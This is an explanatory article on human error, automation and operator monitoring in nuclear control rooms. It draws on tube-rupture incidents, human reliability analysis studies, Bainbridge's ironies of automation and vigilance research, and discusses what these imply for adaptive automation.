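# Human error, trust and overreliance in high-consequence control rooms, and what they mean for AI that adapts to the operator

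## What does a control-room operator do, and what is automation for?

A control room is where a few people run a large technical process, such as a nuclear reactor, a chemical plant, a power grid, a pipeline or a stretch of airspace. Operators are the people responsible for monitoring and controlling the process, and several working together form a crew. Machines do much of the moment-to-moment control, while the crew watches, adjusts and takes over when the machines cannot handle something. Human factors, the field that studies how people work with technical systems, has examined this arrangement for decades, mostly because of how it fails. Engineers are now designing software, some of it AI, that would monitor the operator as well as the plant and step in when the operator's performance seems to drop. Whether that is a good idea depends largely on what operators do.

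### An ordinary shift

Nuclear plants are a convenient example because regulators publish detailed accounts of the work. *International HRA Empirical Study* (Bye, Lois and colleagues, 2011) describes the crews of one plant who took part in simulator experiments at Halden in Norway (HRA is human reliability analysis, which estimates how likely operators are to fail at a task). A shift supervisor keeps the overview and calls meetings. A reactor operator responds to reactor alarms and, in an emergency, reads the procedures. An assisting reactor operator carries out most of the reactor operator's orders, and a turbine operator looks after the turbine and the electrical systems. At least three field operators work out in the plant, where they operate by hand the equipment that can't be operated from the control room.

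Most shifts bring no emergency, but operators still have to monitor the plant. Emilie Roth, who with her colleagues watched and interviewed operators at two Canadian nuclear plants, argues in *Finishing the Interface Design* that monitoring on a normal day is closer to solving problems than to waiting for a signal. Operators found ways to suppress meaningless changes on their displays, make important readings stand out and get information out of the equipment that its designers had not planned for. *There is more to monitoring a nuclear power plant*, the later journal article on this fieldwork, reports strong consistencies between the two plants, although their control rooms differed. A follow-up study, *More About Operator Monitoring under Normal Operations*, covered a more automated plant, where researchers observed eleven operators for about 88 hours. Those operators paced their work to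 avoid overloading themselves, and the computer-based displays required extra knowledge of the interface itself. Three plants is a small sample, but an operator who seems idle may have arranged the work that way, which matters for any machine that tries to judge an operator from outside.

### One upset, four tasks

In a pressurised water reactor, hot radioactive water from the core flows through thousands of thin tubes inside a steam generator, and clean water around the tubes boils into steam that drives the turbine. If a tube breaks, radioactive water leaks into the steam side and can escape from there without passing through the containment building. The crew must find which steam generator is leaking, seal it off (operators say "isolate" it), and then cool the reactor and lower its pressure until the leak stops.

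This happened at Unit 1 of the North Anna plant in Virginia on 15 July 1987. *Steam Generator Tube Failures*, a 1996 review of ten such ruptures by MacDonald, Shah and colleagues, reconstructs the event minute by minute. Its stages fit the four operator tasks that O'Hara and Higgins (2020) use to describe control-room work in *Adaptive Automation*, a review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

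The first task is monitoring and detection, which means noticing when the plant is not behaving as it should. At 6:30 a.m. a radiation alarm sounded on the steam line from generator C, and the level and pressure of the reactor's cooling water began to fall fast. Another radiation monitor had already been alarming erratically for days, and staff had declared it inoperable. Samples that they analysed only after the rupture showed that the leak had been growing in the 24 to 36 hours before it.

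Situation assessment means working out what the signs mean. Here the crew had to determine whether they had a small leak or a full rupture, and in which of the three generators. By the sixteenth minute, the shift supervisor had confirmed that generator C was the faulty one. Response planning, or choosing what to do, had started well before that. In a nuclear plant, it consists largely of finding the right written procedure. The crew began with the procedure for tube leaks at five minutes and moved to the one for ruptures at ten.

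Response implementation means carrying out the chosen response. In practice the tasks overlap, and the operators shut the reactor down by hand at five minutes, before they had confirmed which generator was at fault. They closed the main valves around generator C at sixteen minutes, cut its last steam outlet at eighteen, and began a rapid cooldown at nineteen. By 34 minutes the pressures on the two sides of the broken tube were roughly equal. The plant released very little radioactivity, and MacDonald and colleagues judge the crew's handling "quite good".

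A smaller rupture at Palo Verde in Arizona in 1993 took much longer to handle. The operators first suspected equipment they had put into service a few hours earlier. Of the two monitors that should have pointed to a tube rupture, one was defective, and the automatic safety systems had closed off the line that fed the other. The crew's diagnostic chart used only current readings, not earlier trends and alarms, so it led them to an ordinary reactor shutdown even though by then they suspected a rupture. They confirmed the rupture after 57 minutes and isolated the generator after 174. The two events differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, but the delay at Palo Verde plainly began in the assessment, since the crew had no trouble closing valves.

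### Supervisory control, and why plants automate

Much of what happened at North Anna happened automatically. Emergency pumps, for example, started by themselves twenty seconds after the shutdown. In this kind of work, called supervisory control, a person sets goals, watches automation carry them out and steps in when needed. Sasangohar (2011), in *A Holistic Investigation of Complexity Sources in Human Supervisory Control Domains*, treats the nuclear control room as an example and expects new and modernised rooms to rely more on automation and computerised procedures.

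O'Hara and Higgins list several motives for automating. Some tasks are hard for people to do well, or need more precision than any person has. Designers also hoped to lower workload, the demand that a task places on an operator's limited mental capacity, and to eliminate human error by taking people out of the task. Another motive is to save on labour, which makes up more than half the cost of operating and maintaining a typical nuclear plant. These motives can conflict, because a plant that saves on staff has fewer people to call on when the automation fails.

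Automation also comes in amounts. Take the isolation of a leaking steam generator. In the procedure that Bye and colleagues describe, the control-room operators check the setting of a relief valve and check that two of the generator's water lines are shut. They close the steam supply to a pump and the main steam valve with its bypass, and they stop the backup water supply once the level in the generator passes 10 per cent, so that the tubes stay covered. The manipulations typically take under three minutes. A designer could hand the job to a machine step by step, as in these invented versions:

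| Version | What the machine does | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Displays radiation, levels and pressures | Decides which generator is leaking and closes each valve |
| Advice | Names the suspect generator and lists the valves | Judges the advice and closes the valves |
| Action with consent | Proposes the isolation and performs it after approval | Checks the proposal, then approves or refuses it |
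| Automatic action | Identifies the generator and closes the valves | Watches, and acts as backup if the isolation fails |

At North Anna the valve work took about two of the first eighteen minutes, so a machine that only closed valves would have saved little time. Automating the diagnosis as well could have saved much more, but at Palo Verde the machine would have relied on the same misleading monitors as the crew.

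Researchers use the term "degree of automation" to combine how much authority a machine has with how far along the chain of tasks it goes. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides what a machine can take over into four stages, which roughly match the operator's four tasks: gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. A system that only gathers information has a low degree of automation, and one that goes all the way to acting without approval has a high one. The scale does not rank every pair of systems. It is hard to say, for example, whether a machine that diagnoses perfectly but never acts is more automated than one that acts on command but diagnoses nothing.

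Three more terms describe the operator's side. Situation awareness is the operator's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. For most of the first hour at Palo Verde, the crew had only part of it. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a system will help achieve one's goals under uncertainty. Reliance is the behaviour of using the system or following its output. An operator can distrust a tool and still use it because there is no time to do the job by hand. Reliance can also shift with workload. In a 1972 study by H. W. Sinaiko, people let a computer assign most of the tasks when the load was light and overrode it much more often when the load was heavy.

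### Alarms, aids and automation that changes

An alarm with a fixed threshold automates only detection, and it works the same way whoever is on shift and however busy they are. At the Mihama plant in Japan in 1991, a radiation monitor that normally read 35 counts per minute had its alarm set at 60, and the alarm went off 76 minutes before a tube ruptured.

A decision aid goes further than an alarm by helping the operator assess the situation and plan a response, but it usually doesn't operate the controls. O'Hara and Higgins mention one that identifies severe accidents and recommends responses. Its degree of automation is higher than an alarm's but can be just as fixed.

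With adaptive automation, the degree of automation changes during operation in response to the operator, the plant or events. The condition that sets off the change is called the trigger, and it might be a reactor shutdown or a measured sign of overload. With adaptable automation, the degree changes only when the operator asks. O'Hara and Higgins use "adaptive" for both and count the operator's command as one more trigger, but they recognise a trade-off between the two. Asking for help is an extra task that may come when the operator has least time for it. An unrequested change spares the operator that task but can distract or disorient them.

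Real systems can be both adaptable and adaptive. For normal operation of its Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, General Electric designed a control system with three settings (manual, advisory and automatic). The system is adaptable because the operator chooses the setting. It is also adaptive because it switches to manual by itself when it detects an abnormal condition, such as a reactor shutdown. Other automatic systems still protect the reactor, but the crew has to take back the routine controls during the abnormal condition.

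### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had described the trouble with that pattern long before. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper of five pages, begins with a designer who regards the operator as unreliable and wants to design the operator out. The designer automates whatever can be automated. What remains is whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, so the operator inherits an arbitrary collection of tasks, with little thought given to supporting them. (The designer makes mistakes too, and these are another source of operating trouble.)

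The operator's remaining work is to watch the automation and take over when it fails. Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new setting with few actions, while a novice makes it swing around the target. Bainbridge argues that after a long period of only watching, the expert may have become a novice again. Yet operators usually take over when something is already wrong, so they need to have more skill and less workload than average.

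Knowledge fades in the same way, because people recall best what they use often. They learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. Operators also need to know what the process is doing now. In manual plants, they might come in fifteen to thirty minutes before taking over to get a feel for it. Someone who has to step in suddenly does not have that time and must act on very little information.

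Monitoring is no easier, because people are bad at paying attention for long to a display on which almost nothing happens. Operators must also check that the automation is doing its job properly, even though the plant installed it because it does that job better than they do. If a computer can weigh more factors than any person, and do it faster, the operator cannot follow each decision and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

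Bainbridge recommends training operators by having them control the process by hand for part of each shift or, failing that, use a simulator. Nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has foreseen, so the training has to teach general strategies. She calls it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automated systems may require the greatest investment in operator training, because operators rarely need to intervene.

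Most of this is reasoning backed by other people's studies, and Bainbridge tested none of it herself. The Canadian fieldwork qualifies one part, since the operators there were far from passive. Her central argument has still lasted well. O'Hara and Higgins reviewed the field 37 years later and concluded that the problems described in the early 1980s remain unsolved. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) applies the argument to the human-factors profession, which tends to treat variation in how people perform as a problem to control. According to the paper, few of the profession's remedies, such as procedures and training, would work without that variation. Palo Verde gives this some support, because the crew suspected the right fault while the official chart was still leading them to the wrong one.

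### Why a list of strengths does not settle it

An older, simpler way to divide work between people and machines comes from the psychologist Paul Fitts, who in 1951 listed what each does better. Designers who use a "Fitts list" assign each task to whichever side is stronger in the abilities it needs. One objection is that such lists date quickly because machines improve, but a newer list could fix that.

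The more serious objection is that automating one task can alter the next. Parasuraman and colleagues write that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". Bainbridge explains that an automatic controller that corrects for a fault can hide it, since the reading that would have drifted stays where it should be. Something like this happened during the 1989 tube rupture at the McGuire plant in North Carolina. Water was leaking into generator B, but its level stayed fairly constant while the flow of feedwater into it fell, presumably because the level control was compensating. The operators recognised a leak at once from the combination of readings, but anyone watching the level alone would have seen almost no sign of it. A machine may well be better than a person at holding a level steady, as a Fitts list would correctly show, but the list leaves out how automating that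 task affects the person who has to spot the leak.

The best division of work also depends on what else the operator is doing. Bainbridge cites experiments by Ephrath and Young in which manual control worked better for a single loop, but the autopilot worked better in a busy cockpit simulator. In another study by Ephrath, computer help made overall performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

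## How often do operators err, and how much do crews differ?

The designer in Bainbridge's paper wants to remove operators because they are unreliable. Human reliability analysis is used to estimate how unreliable they are. For a given task, such as isolating a leaking steam generator, an analyst estimates the human error probability, which is the chance that a crew fails at the task in defined conditions. This probability goes into a risk model of the whole plant, along with the failure rates of pumps and valves. Few of these probabilities come from counting errors in real accidents, because such accidents are very rare.

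### A nominal rate and its multipliers

Many methods start with a nominal probability for the type of task and multiply it by performance shaping factors, which are conditions such as stress or poor displays that make failure more or less likely. SPAR-H, which US regulators and plants widely use, is one such method. Boring and Blackman describe it as having separate nominal rates for mental tasks and for actions, plus eight factors with a multiplier for each level of severity. Its 2005 manual sets the nominal rate at 0.01 for a diagnosis and 0.001 for an action. The factors are available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, ergonomics, fitness for duty and work processes.

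Suppose a crew must diagnose a fault with barely adequate time (multiplier 10), under high stress (2), in a highly complex situation (5), and everything else is normal. The combined multiplier is 10 × 2 × 5 = 100, so simple multiplication gives:

0.01 × 100 = 1.0

This would mean that every crew fails every time, which is not a believable estimate for trained people. Poor work processes (2) on top would raise the result to 2.0, and no probability can exceed 1. When three or more factors are adverse, the manual therefore tells the analyst to use a correction:

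corrected probability = (nominal × multiplier) ÷ (nominal × (multiplier − 1) + 1)

Here that is 1.0 ÷ (0.01 × 99 + 1) = 1.0 ÷ 1.99, or about 0.50. The formula in effect multiplies the odds of failure instead of the probability. Odds of 1 to 99 become 100 to 99, so failure is slightly more likely than success. The result stays below 1 no matter how many factors are applied.

The calculation is more precise than its inputs. If the analyst rates the available time as normal, only two adverse factors remain, the correction no longer applies, and the estimate drops from 0.50 to 0.10. The uncertainty ranges around such estimates are also rough. Greco, Podofillini and Dang (2021), in *A Bayesian model to treat within-category and crew-to-crew variability*, reviewed how the established methods set these ranges and found that all but one relied mainly on expert judgement. Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra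 (2022) set out a newer method from the NRC's staff in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, but researchers have tested the older methods more thoroughly against real crews.

### Two tests against licensed crews

Two large studies compared analysts' predictions with how crews performed. In the International HRA Empirical Study, 14 licensed crews worked through simulated accidents at Halden. The NRC's final report, *The International HRA Empirical Study*, assesses 14 analyses by organisations that included regulators, research institutes and a power plant. Almost every team of analysts used a different method, so a disagreement between two teams could come from the methods or from the people applying them. The US study had only four crews, but it addressed this problem by giving each of four methods to two or three teams, nine in all. It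 also let analysts visit the plant and interview its trainers, which the international teams could not do (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016, *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study*).

The international study used two kinds of accident, each in a simple and a complex version. The first was a steam generator tube rupture like the one at North Anna. In the complex version, a steam pipe also broke, the reactor shut down at once, and the radiation readings that normally reveal the leaking generator failed without the crew knowing.

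The second accident was a total loss of feedwater, the water that steam generators need to carry heat away from the reactor. If the crew can't restore it, they must "bleed and feed", which means starting the emergency injection pumps and opening relief valves so that water passes through the reactor's own cooling system. The procedure calls for this when the water level falls below 12 per cent in two of the three generators, or when reactor pressure is too high. In the complex version, two of the three level gauges stuck slightly above 12 per cent while the generators emptied, so the readings would never meet the level condition. Crews could also try to restore feedwater with a weakened pump, but this could not work in time.

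*Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2016) gives the failures for each task. Simulator problems left usable data from only ten crews for the loss-of-feedwater scenario.

| Task in the international study | Failures, simple version | Failures, complex version |
|---|---|---|
| Identify and isolate the leaking generator | 1 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
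| Cool the reactor down quickly | 1 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Lower the reactor's pressure quickly | 1 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| Stop the emergency injection | 0 of 14 | Not assessed |
| Shut off a leaking relief valve, indicator reads "open" | Not assessed | 0 of 7 |
| Shut off a leaking relief valve, indicator reads "closed" | Not assessed | 7 of 7 |
| Start bleed and feed before the generators boil dry | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
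| Start it within 25 minutes after they boil dry | No crew was this late | 0 of 7 |

Crews failed 3 of 66 task attempts in the simple versions and 23 of 73 in the complex ones, where most failures involved a missing or false reading. In the clearest case, every crew had just used a relief valve to lower the pressure and tried to close it again, but it stayed partly open. They had five minutes to shut a second valve behind it. All seven crews whose indicator correctly read "open" shut the second valve in time, while none of the seven whose indicator read "closed" did. The difference came entirely from the display, not from the crews' skill.

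The US results follow the same pattern. All three crews that faced a standard tube rupture handled it. In a loss of feedwater, a running pump showed full flow although none of its water reached the steam generators, but all four crews recognised this and started bleed and feed in time. A tube then ruptured in the first generator they refilled, where the incoming water could mask the leak and there was at first no radiation to detect. Three of the four crews failed to isolate that generator and control its pressure in time. In another scenario, an electrical failure set off a large number of alarms while the reactor's main coolant pumps lost the cooling for their seals. Crews had to stop those pumps within a minute of recognising the loss and start a backup pump before the seals overheated, and all four failed.

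These results do not mean that nuclear crews fail a third of their hard tasks in real life. The researchers designed the complex scenarios to be difficult, and Liao and colleagues describe such combinations of faults as rare. The researchers also set stricter deadlines than an ordinary risk assessment would. Crews that missed a deadline often completed the task soon afterwards, as all seven late crews did in the loss of feedwater.

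### What no failures in 14 runs can show

Crews stopped the emergency injection successfully in all 14 runs, but that is too few runs to estimate their failure rate closely. A task with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would give 14 clean runs about 99 per cent of the time. At 1 in 100, the figure is 87 per cent, and even at 1 in 10 it is 23 per cent. The result therefore rules out only very high failure rates.

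The researchers expressed this with Bayesian statistics, which starts from a prior distribution (how plausible each failure rate seems before the test) and updates it with the results. The Jeffreys prior is one standard choice that assumes very little. With 14 successes and no failures, it gives a 90 per cent range for the failure rate of about 0.00014 to 0.13, so the top is roughly 900 times the bottom. Seven failures in 14 runs give a proportionally much tighter range, from about 0.3 to 0.7.

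Liao and colleagues found that the choice between standard priors barely changed the ends of these ranges but strongly affected their means and medians, so they used only the ranges. For the tasks with no failures, the middle values were between 0.01 and 0.1, which reflects the small sample more than the crews' performance. It takes about 3,000 runs without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that a failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, and no control-room experiment has nearly enough crews for that.

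The researchers also ranked the tasks by difficulty, using near-failures, how badly a crew missed a deadline and how much it visibly struggled. The ranking is partly subjective, but it distinguishes tasks with similar failure counts. In the simple tube rupture, for instance, lowering the pressure and isolating the generator each had one failure, but crews had more trouble lowering the pressure.

### How well did the analysts predict?

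The analysts broadly recognised which tasks were hardest. For the tube ruptures, most gave clearly higher failure probabilities to the task with the false "closed" indicator and to isolating the generator in the complex version. But even after Liao and colleagues removed the highest and lowest estimate for each task, the remaining estimates differed by a factor of roughly 30 to 100 for the tube ruptures and about 10 for the loss of feedwater. No method was consistently more pessimistic than the others. Some analyses barely distinguished tasks that no crew had failed from tasks that most crews had failed.

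The smaller spread for the loss of feedwater may not reflect general progress, because by then the analysts had discussed the tube-rupture results and knew more about these particular crews. The tasks were also more alike, since they all involved the same operation with different deadlines.

Many analysts underestimated the difficulty of the hardest tasks, but many also greatly overestimated the chance that crews would fail to start bleed and feed within 25 minutes of the generators boiling dry. This was usually because they assumed that missing the first deadline makes a crew more likely to miss the second, an effect known in human reliability analysis as dependence. None of the teams allowed for the possibility that failing once makes a crew less likely to fail again. Yet the seven crews that missed the first deadline had more time and more cues by then, and all seven acted soon after it.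 An adaptive system that treated one late action as a sign of further failure could make the same mistake, although this is an inference from a single task.

The US study could separate the effect of the method from the effect of the analyst. Teams using the same method still disagreed, so a good part of the spread comes from the people applying it. Across all nine teams, estimates for most tasks differed by a factor of about 10 to 30. The standard tube rupture, which every team correctly called the easiest task, had the widest spread, about a factor of 1,000, because of two outlying estimates. Forester and colleagues list several reasons for such differences, including that teams formed different impressions when they interviewed the trainers and that some analysts adjusted their inputs to compensate for a method's poor treatment of diagnosis.

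Agreement between teams was no sign of accuracy either. They agreed best on bleed and feed after a late automatic shutdown, a task that never arose because every crew shut the reactor down by hand first. Two or three teams per method are too few to rank the methods with any confidence. The study does show that a published error probability involves a large amount of judgement that isn't visible in the single figure.

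### Where the crews parted

The international crews all had the same scenarios, procedures and training but still took different routes. Liao and colleagues trace some of the variation to the first few minutes. One crew acts a little earlier than another, the plant responds, and the two crews then see different readings at different times. Crews also moved through the written procedures at different speeds and switched from one to another at different points.

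The crews also differed in how they divided tasks, shared information and made decisions. A typical difficulty arose when one operator left to handle a separate task while the others continued with the procedure. When that operator reported back, the others were concentrating on something else and could miss the significance of the report. The crew might then carry on when they needed to reassess the plant.

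Operators also misread or skipped steps, even clearly written ones, and even when signing off each step. Slips like these were often easy to catch and correct, but mistakes in understanding the situation tended to have worse consequences. Some operators checked a reading once, moved on, and did not notice when it later reversed. Others followed the text literally although they understood its purpose and could see that waiting would make things worse. Liao and colleagues suspect that operators read literally partly to cope with stress, because it minimizes mental effort.

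This helps explain why crews differed more in complex scenarios. In a standard tube rupture, the procedure fits the state of the plant and already sets out much of what the crew should do. When a gauge gives a false reading or two faults overlap, the procedure no longer covers the case in enough detail, and the crew has to decide what to believe and whether to depart from the procedure. Differences in knowledge and teamwork then affect the result much more.

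Which crew performs better can depend on the task. Joe and Boring (2014), in *Individual Differences in Human Reliability Analysis*, cite a Halden review by Heimdal on how strictly crews follow procedures. Crews that followed procedures word for word were faster on simple tasks, while crews from plants that allowed more discretion were faster and more accurate on complex ones. The crew that does best in a routine exercise might therefore be the wrong choice for an unusual accident.

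### Are the differences knowable?

Most risk models represent an average crew and treat departures from it as chance. Joe and Boring argue that differences between people are epistemic (due to ignorance, so further study can remove them) rather than aleatory (random, so it can't). Better knowledge of the causes, they argue, would make some of the variation predictable.

Some of the evidence on why performance differs comes directly from nuclear operators. A study of Japanese nuclear crews by Toquam and colleagues linked performance to the task, members' abilities and personalities, and team qualities such as cohesion and communication. Other researchers linked nuclear operators' performance to emotional stability, perceptual speed and memory. Much of the rest comes from general psychology. For instance, people with greater cognitive ability make fewer errors on certain reasoning problems,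 and people who generally seek risk make riskier choices when the odds are unclear.

More recent work for the NRC supports the same conclusion. In *Effects of Automation Level and Task Demands on Workload, Performance, and Trust*, Watkins, Grasso and colleagues measured participants' general disposition to trust automation, then had them act as reactor operators. That disposition predicted how they used and judged the automation. Measuring a trait before performance is the right design for testing whether differences between people can be known in advance, though this result concerns how people use and judge automation, not whether they fail at an emergency task.

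However, Joe and Boring report only that these relationships exist, not how strong they are, and a real cause may still predict very little. Plants also select operators for mental ability and then train them extensively, so ability varies less in a control room than in the general population. Joe and Boring accept this, and see no reason to expect similar crews to perform very differently in well-trained and well-understood situations. They expect differences mostly when a situation is ambiguous or complex.

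A harder problem is that each crew ran each scenario only once. In the complex tube rupture, seven of 14 crews failed to isolate the generator. About seven would fail if every crew had the same even chance of failing, but seven would also fail if half the crews were certain to fail and the rest certain to succeed. Only repeated runs by the same crews could distinguish the two cases. The observers did find plausible causes for particular outcomes, such as a missed report, but explaining a failure afterwards is much easier than predicting which crew will fail.

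Joe and Boring are right that the differences between crews have causes, and that treating them all as noise discards information. But nobody has established how much of the variation a plant could predict, and the relief-valve result shows that a bad display can matter more than anything about the crew.

The term "individual differences" covers three kinds of variation, which is part of the difficulty. First, people differ in fairly stable ways. For example, Joe and Boring note that a level of stress that brings one operator to peak performance may sharply degrade another's, yet SPAR-H applies the same multiplier to both. Second, crews differ, and not only because their members do. Some failures occur between people, as when one operator reports something and nobody takes it in. Third, the same person varies. Greco and colleagues note that response times, attention and alertness change over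 time, so a crew could fail a scenario one day and succeed on another.

The two HRA studies provide almost no evidence on this last kind of variation, because no crew repeated a scenario at the start and end of a shift. A system that steps in when an operator's performance drops has to detect that kind of change, so comparisons between crews probably offer little help in setting a threshold for an individual operator.

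### Putting the variation into the estimate

Larger data sets may eventually help. Two programmes, SACADA and HuREX, collect simulator results over many years and sort them by type of task and conditions. Pooling these results, the obvious way to use them, can make a failure probability look more precisely known than it is. Greco and colleagues illustrate this with invented figures in which crews with conflicting readings misdiagnose a tube rupture in 3 of 50 runs and a small coolant leak in 7 of 50. Pooling gives 10 failures in 100 runs, or 0.10. As more results arrive, the range around that average narrows, even if the two events have different failure probabilities.

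Only the average has become precise, and the failure probability for a particular crew in a particular plant may be well above or below it. Greco and colleagues therefore model the probability as varying in two layers. Each task, in its own scenario and plant, has its own failure probability, drawn from a distribution. Each crew's probability is then scattered around the value for that task. In the version they tested, both layers are lognormal, meaning that the logarithms of the probabilities form a bell curve. If the two layers have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ on that logarithmic scale, the total standard deviation is √(σ₁² + σ₂²).

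They tested the model on artificial data for which they knew the true probabilities. In one case, 90 per cent of those probabilities lay between 0.025 and 0.10, with a median of 0.05.

| Estimate of the middle 90 per cent | After 200 runs | After 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| True spread | 0.025 to 0.10 | 0.025 to 0.10 |
| Pooled data | 0.032 to 0.083 | 0.046 to 0.071 |
| Variability model | 0.003 to 0.14 | 0.011 to 0.14 |

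As more data are added, the pooled estimate covers fewer and fewer of the real crews and plants. The variability model slowly improves, but its range starts out far too wide and took about 300 runs to become narrow enough for practical use in this case. For failure probabilities below 0.001, Greco and colleagues estimate that it would take more than 10,000 runs, unless the analyst starts from a well-informed prior.

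The model doesn't settle the argument about knowable causes. The version Greco and colleagues tested has only one run per crew, so it estimates the combined spread without separating the effect of the crews from that of their tasks and plants. It also assumes that a crew's result on one task has no bearing on its result on another, so it can't represent a consistently weak or strong crew. Greco and colleagues say they treat some crew characteristics as random because present models cannot predict them. Their position is close to Joe and Boring's, but Greco and colleagues are less optimistic that much can be done about this soon.

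### Can students stand in for operators?

Licensed operators are scarce and expensive, so experiments with hundreds of runs are hard to arrange. *Systematic Human Performance Data Collection Using Nuclear Power Plant Simulator* (Hughes, D'Agostino and colleagues, 2023) describes how the NRC's Human Performance Test Facility, a research programme with the University of Central Florida, tried using students instead. The students trained for the role of reactor operator on simplified control panels and did three kinds of task: checking a reading once, watching a reading for a change (detection), and operating a control. Detection was always the most difficult and produced the highest workload.

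Researchers in this programme make the simulator easier for students to try to give them the same type and level of workload as a real operator has on the real panels, an approach they call "equal but different". Lin, Matthews and colleagues (2022), in *Novices as Models of Expert Operators*, tested whether this works by comparing 71 students with 18 former operators on the same type of touchscreen simulator. Another 30 former operators used a conventional simulator with physical controls. Lin and colleagues found no significant difference between the students and the operators on the touchscreen, either on a standard workload questionnaire or on measures of heart rhythm, brain activity and blood flow. The questionnaire ratings differed more between the two groups of operators, who used different simulators.

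The evidence from Lin and colleagues supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that students can serve as models of experts. Failing to find a difference in workload does not show that two groups are equal, especially with only 18 people in one of them. The operators' ratings were generally lower, and on a second questionnaire they reported significantly less demand on three of the scales, including judging positions and quantities. The programme had also adjusted the work so that the workload would match, so a match shows that the adjustment succeeded. Because the study compared workload and not error rates, it leaves open whether students make the same errors as operators.

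*Comparing Operator Workload and Performance Between Digitized and Analog Simulated Environments* (Hughes, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues, 2023) summarises an earlier experiment in which former operators used the full, unsimplified panels. Their performance and workload followed trends similar to the students'. A re-analysis that the NRC published in 2025 found that both groups rated their workload lower than the physiological measures suggested. Findings like these make students useful for comparing displays, or for learning which simple tasks are most demanding.

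The student experiments are much less useful for understanding the failures that troubled the licensed crews. Hughes, D'Agostino and colleagues limited the students to tasks that rely on practised skills or explicit rules, because students lack the knowledge to reason about a reactor. An experimenter also played the supervisor in every session, because real crews can succeed in many different ways, which makes a controlled experiment difficult. These were sensible ways to get clean measurements, but they removed the hard diagnosis and most of the differences between crews. A finding about how tiring it is to watch a gauge may well apply to operators, but the programme offers no such basis for predicting who will recognise a tube rupture when the radiation readings have failed, because its students never had to do that.

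## Why do people miss rare events while monitoring?

Monitoring a reading for changes was the hardest task for the NRC's students. Psychologists have studied this kind of work since the Second World War, when British radar observers flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, looking for the small blips that marked German submarines. The observers were well trained and had an obvious motive to concentrate, but the longer they watched, the more blips they missed. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

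### Mackworth's clock

In a study published in 1948, Mackworth had people watch a plain dial whose pointer moved round in equal steps, and report whenever it jumped two steps at once. Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* puts the rate at about 12 double jumps per half-hour, and a full session lasted two hours. Detection accuracy fell by about 10 per cent in the first half-hour and then declined more slowly until the end, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from a US National Research Council study of tank crews.

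He also looked for ways to stop the decline. People who watched for half an hour and then rested for half an hour recovered fully. A telephone call or feedback on results could also reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, according to Klein and Feltmate's *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research. Noyes writes in a short history of the subject that amphetamines also helped for a while.

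People get worse at detecting rare signals as a period of watching goes on, a pattern researchers call the vigilance decrement. *Predicting Human Performance III* (Teichner, 1972) pooled 37 experiments and found that the loss was rapid, small and essentially complete after about 35 minutes. People also miss a good many signals before any decline begins. In three early experiments that Klein and Feltmate plot together, detection fell from about 85 to 75 per cent in one and from around 70 to just above 50 per cent in the other two.

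### Less able, or more cautious?

A watcher's detection rate can fall because they have become worse at telling signals from ordinary events, or because they have become less willing to report a doubtful signal. Signal detection theory separates these two causes. It assumes that every event leaves an impression of some strength. The strengths for ordinary events form one bell curve, and those for signals form a second that is centred higher but overlaps the first. The watcher reports a signal whenever the impression is stronger than some cut-off.

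The calculation needs the hit rate H (the share of signals that the watcher reports) and the false-alarm rate F (the share of ordinary events that the watcher wrongly reports). The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations from the middle of a normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. If both curves have the same width, then:

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

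Sensitivity is the distance between the two curves. The criterion is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between them, and a higher value means a more cautious watcher. In these invented figures, hits fall by the same amount for opposite reasons:

| Stage of the watch | Hits | False alarms | Sensitivity d′ | Criterion c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0 |
| Later, if more cautious | 69% | 7% | 2.0 | 0.5 |
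| Later, if less able | 69% | 31% | 1.0 | 0 |

A watcher who has become cautious can still tell a signal from noise as well as before, but needs stronger evidence before reporting one. Feedback or a different instruction may be enough to correct this, while a clearer display helps a watcher who can no longer tell the two apart.

Researchers disagreed early on about which of these happens. In 1963 Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory attributed the effect of time to a stricter criterion, while Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor found a steady loss of sensitivity. Raja Parasuraman proposed a way to reconcile these findings in 1979. Some of his listeners had to detect a tone inside a burst of noise. Others had to notice when a tone was slightly louder than usual, which meant comparing it with their memory of the usual tone. The criterion became stricter in every condition, but sensitivity fell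 only when people had to compare with memory and the sounds came quickly, at 30 a minute rather than 15.

See and colleagues (1995) then pooled 42 studies with 138 experimental conditions. Klein and Feltmate report that sensitivity fell in the great majority of them. The average drop between the first and last part of a watch was 0.73, in units of the experiments' random variation over time. Those units leave out stable differences between people, so the figure looks larger than an ordinary effect size would. For tasks that involved comparing a sensory signal with one held in memory, the predicted drop grew from almost nothing at the slowest pace to about 1.0 at the fastest. See and colleagues concluded that real losses of sensitivity were much more common than people had thought.

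Critics have since challenged that conclusion because watchers in most experiments make very few false alarms. Suppose a watcher starts with 84 per cent hits and 0.13 per cent false alarms, then becomes more cautious and drops to 69 per cent hits and 0.02 per cent false alarms. Sensitivity is 4.0 both times. But among 300 ordinary events, the experimenter will most likely count no false alarms in either period, see only the drop in hits, and wrongly record a loss of sensitivity.

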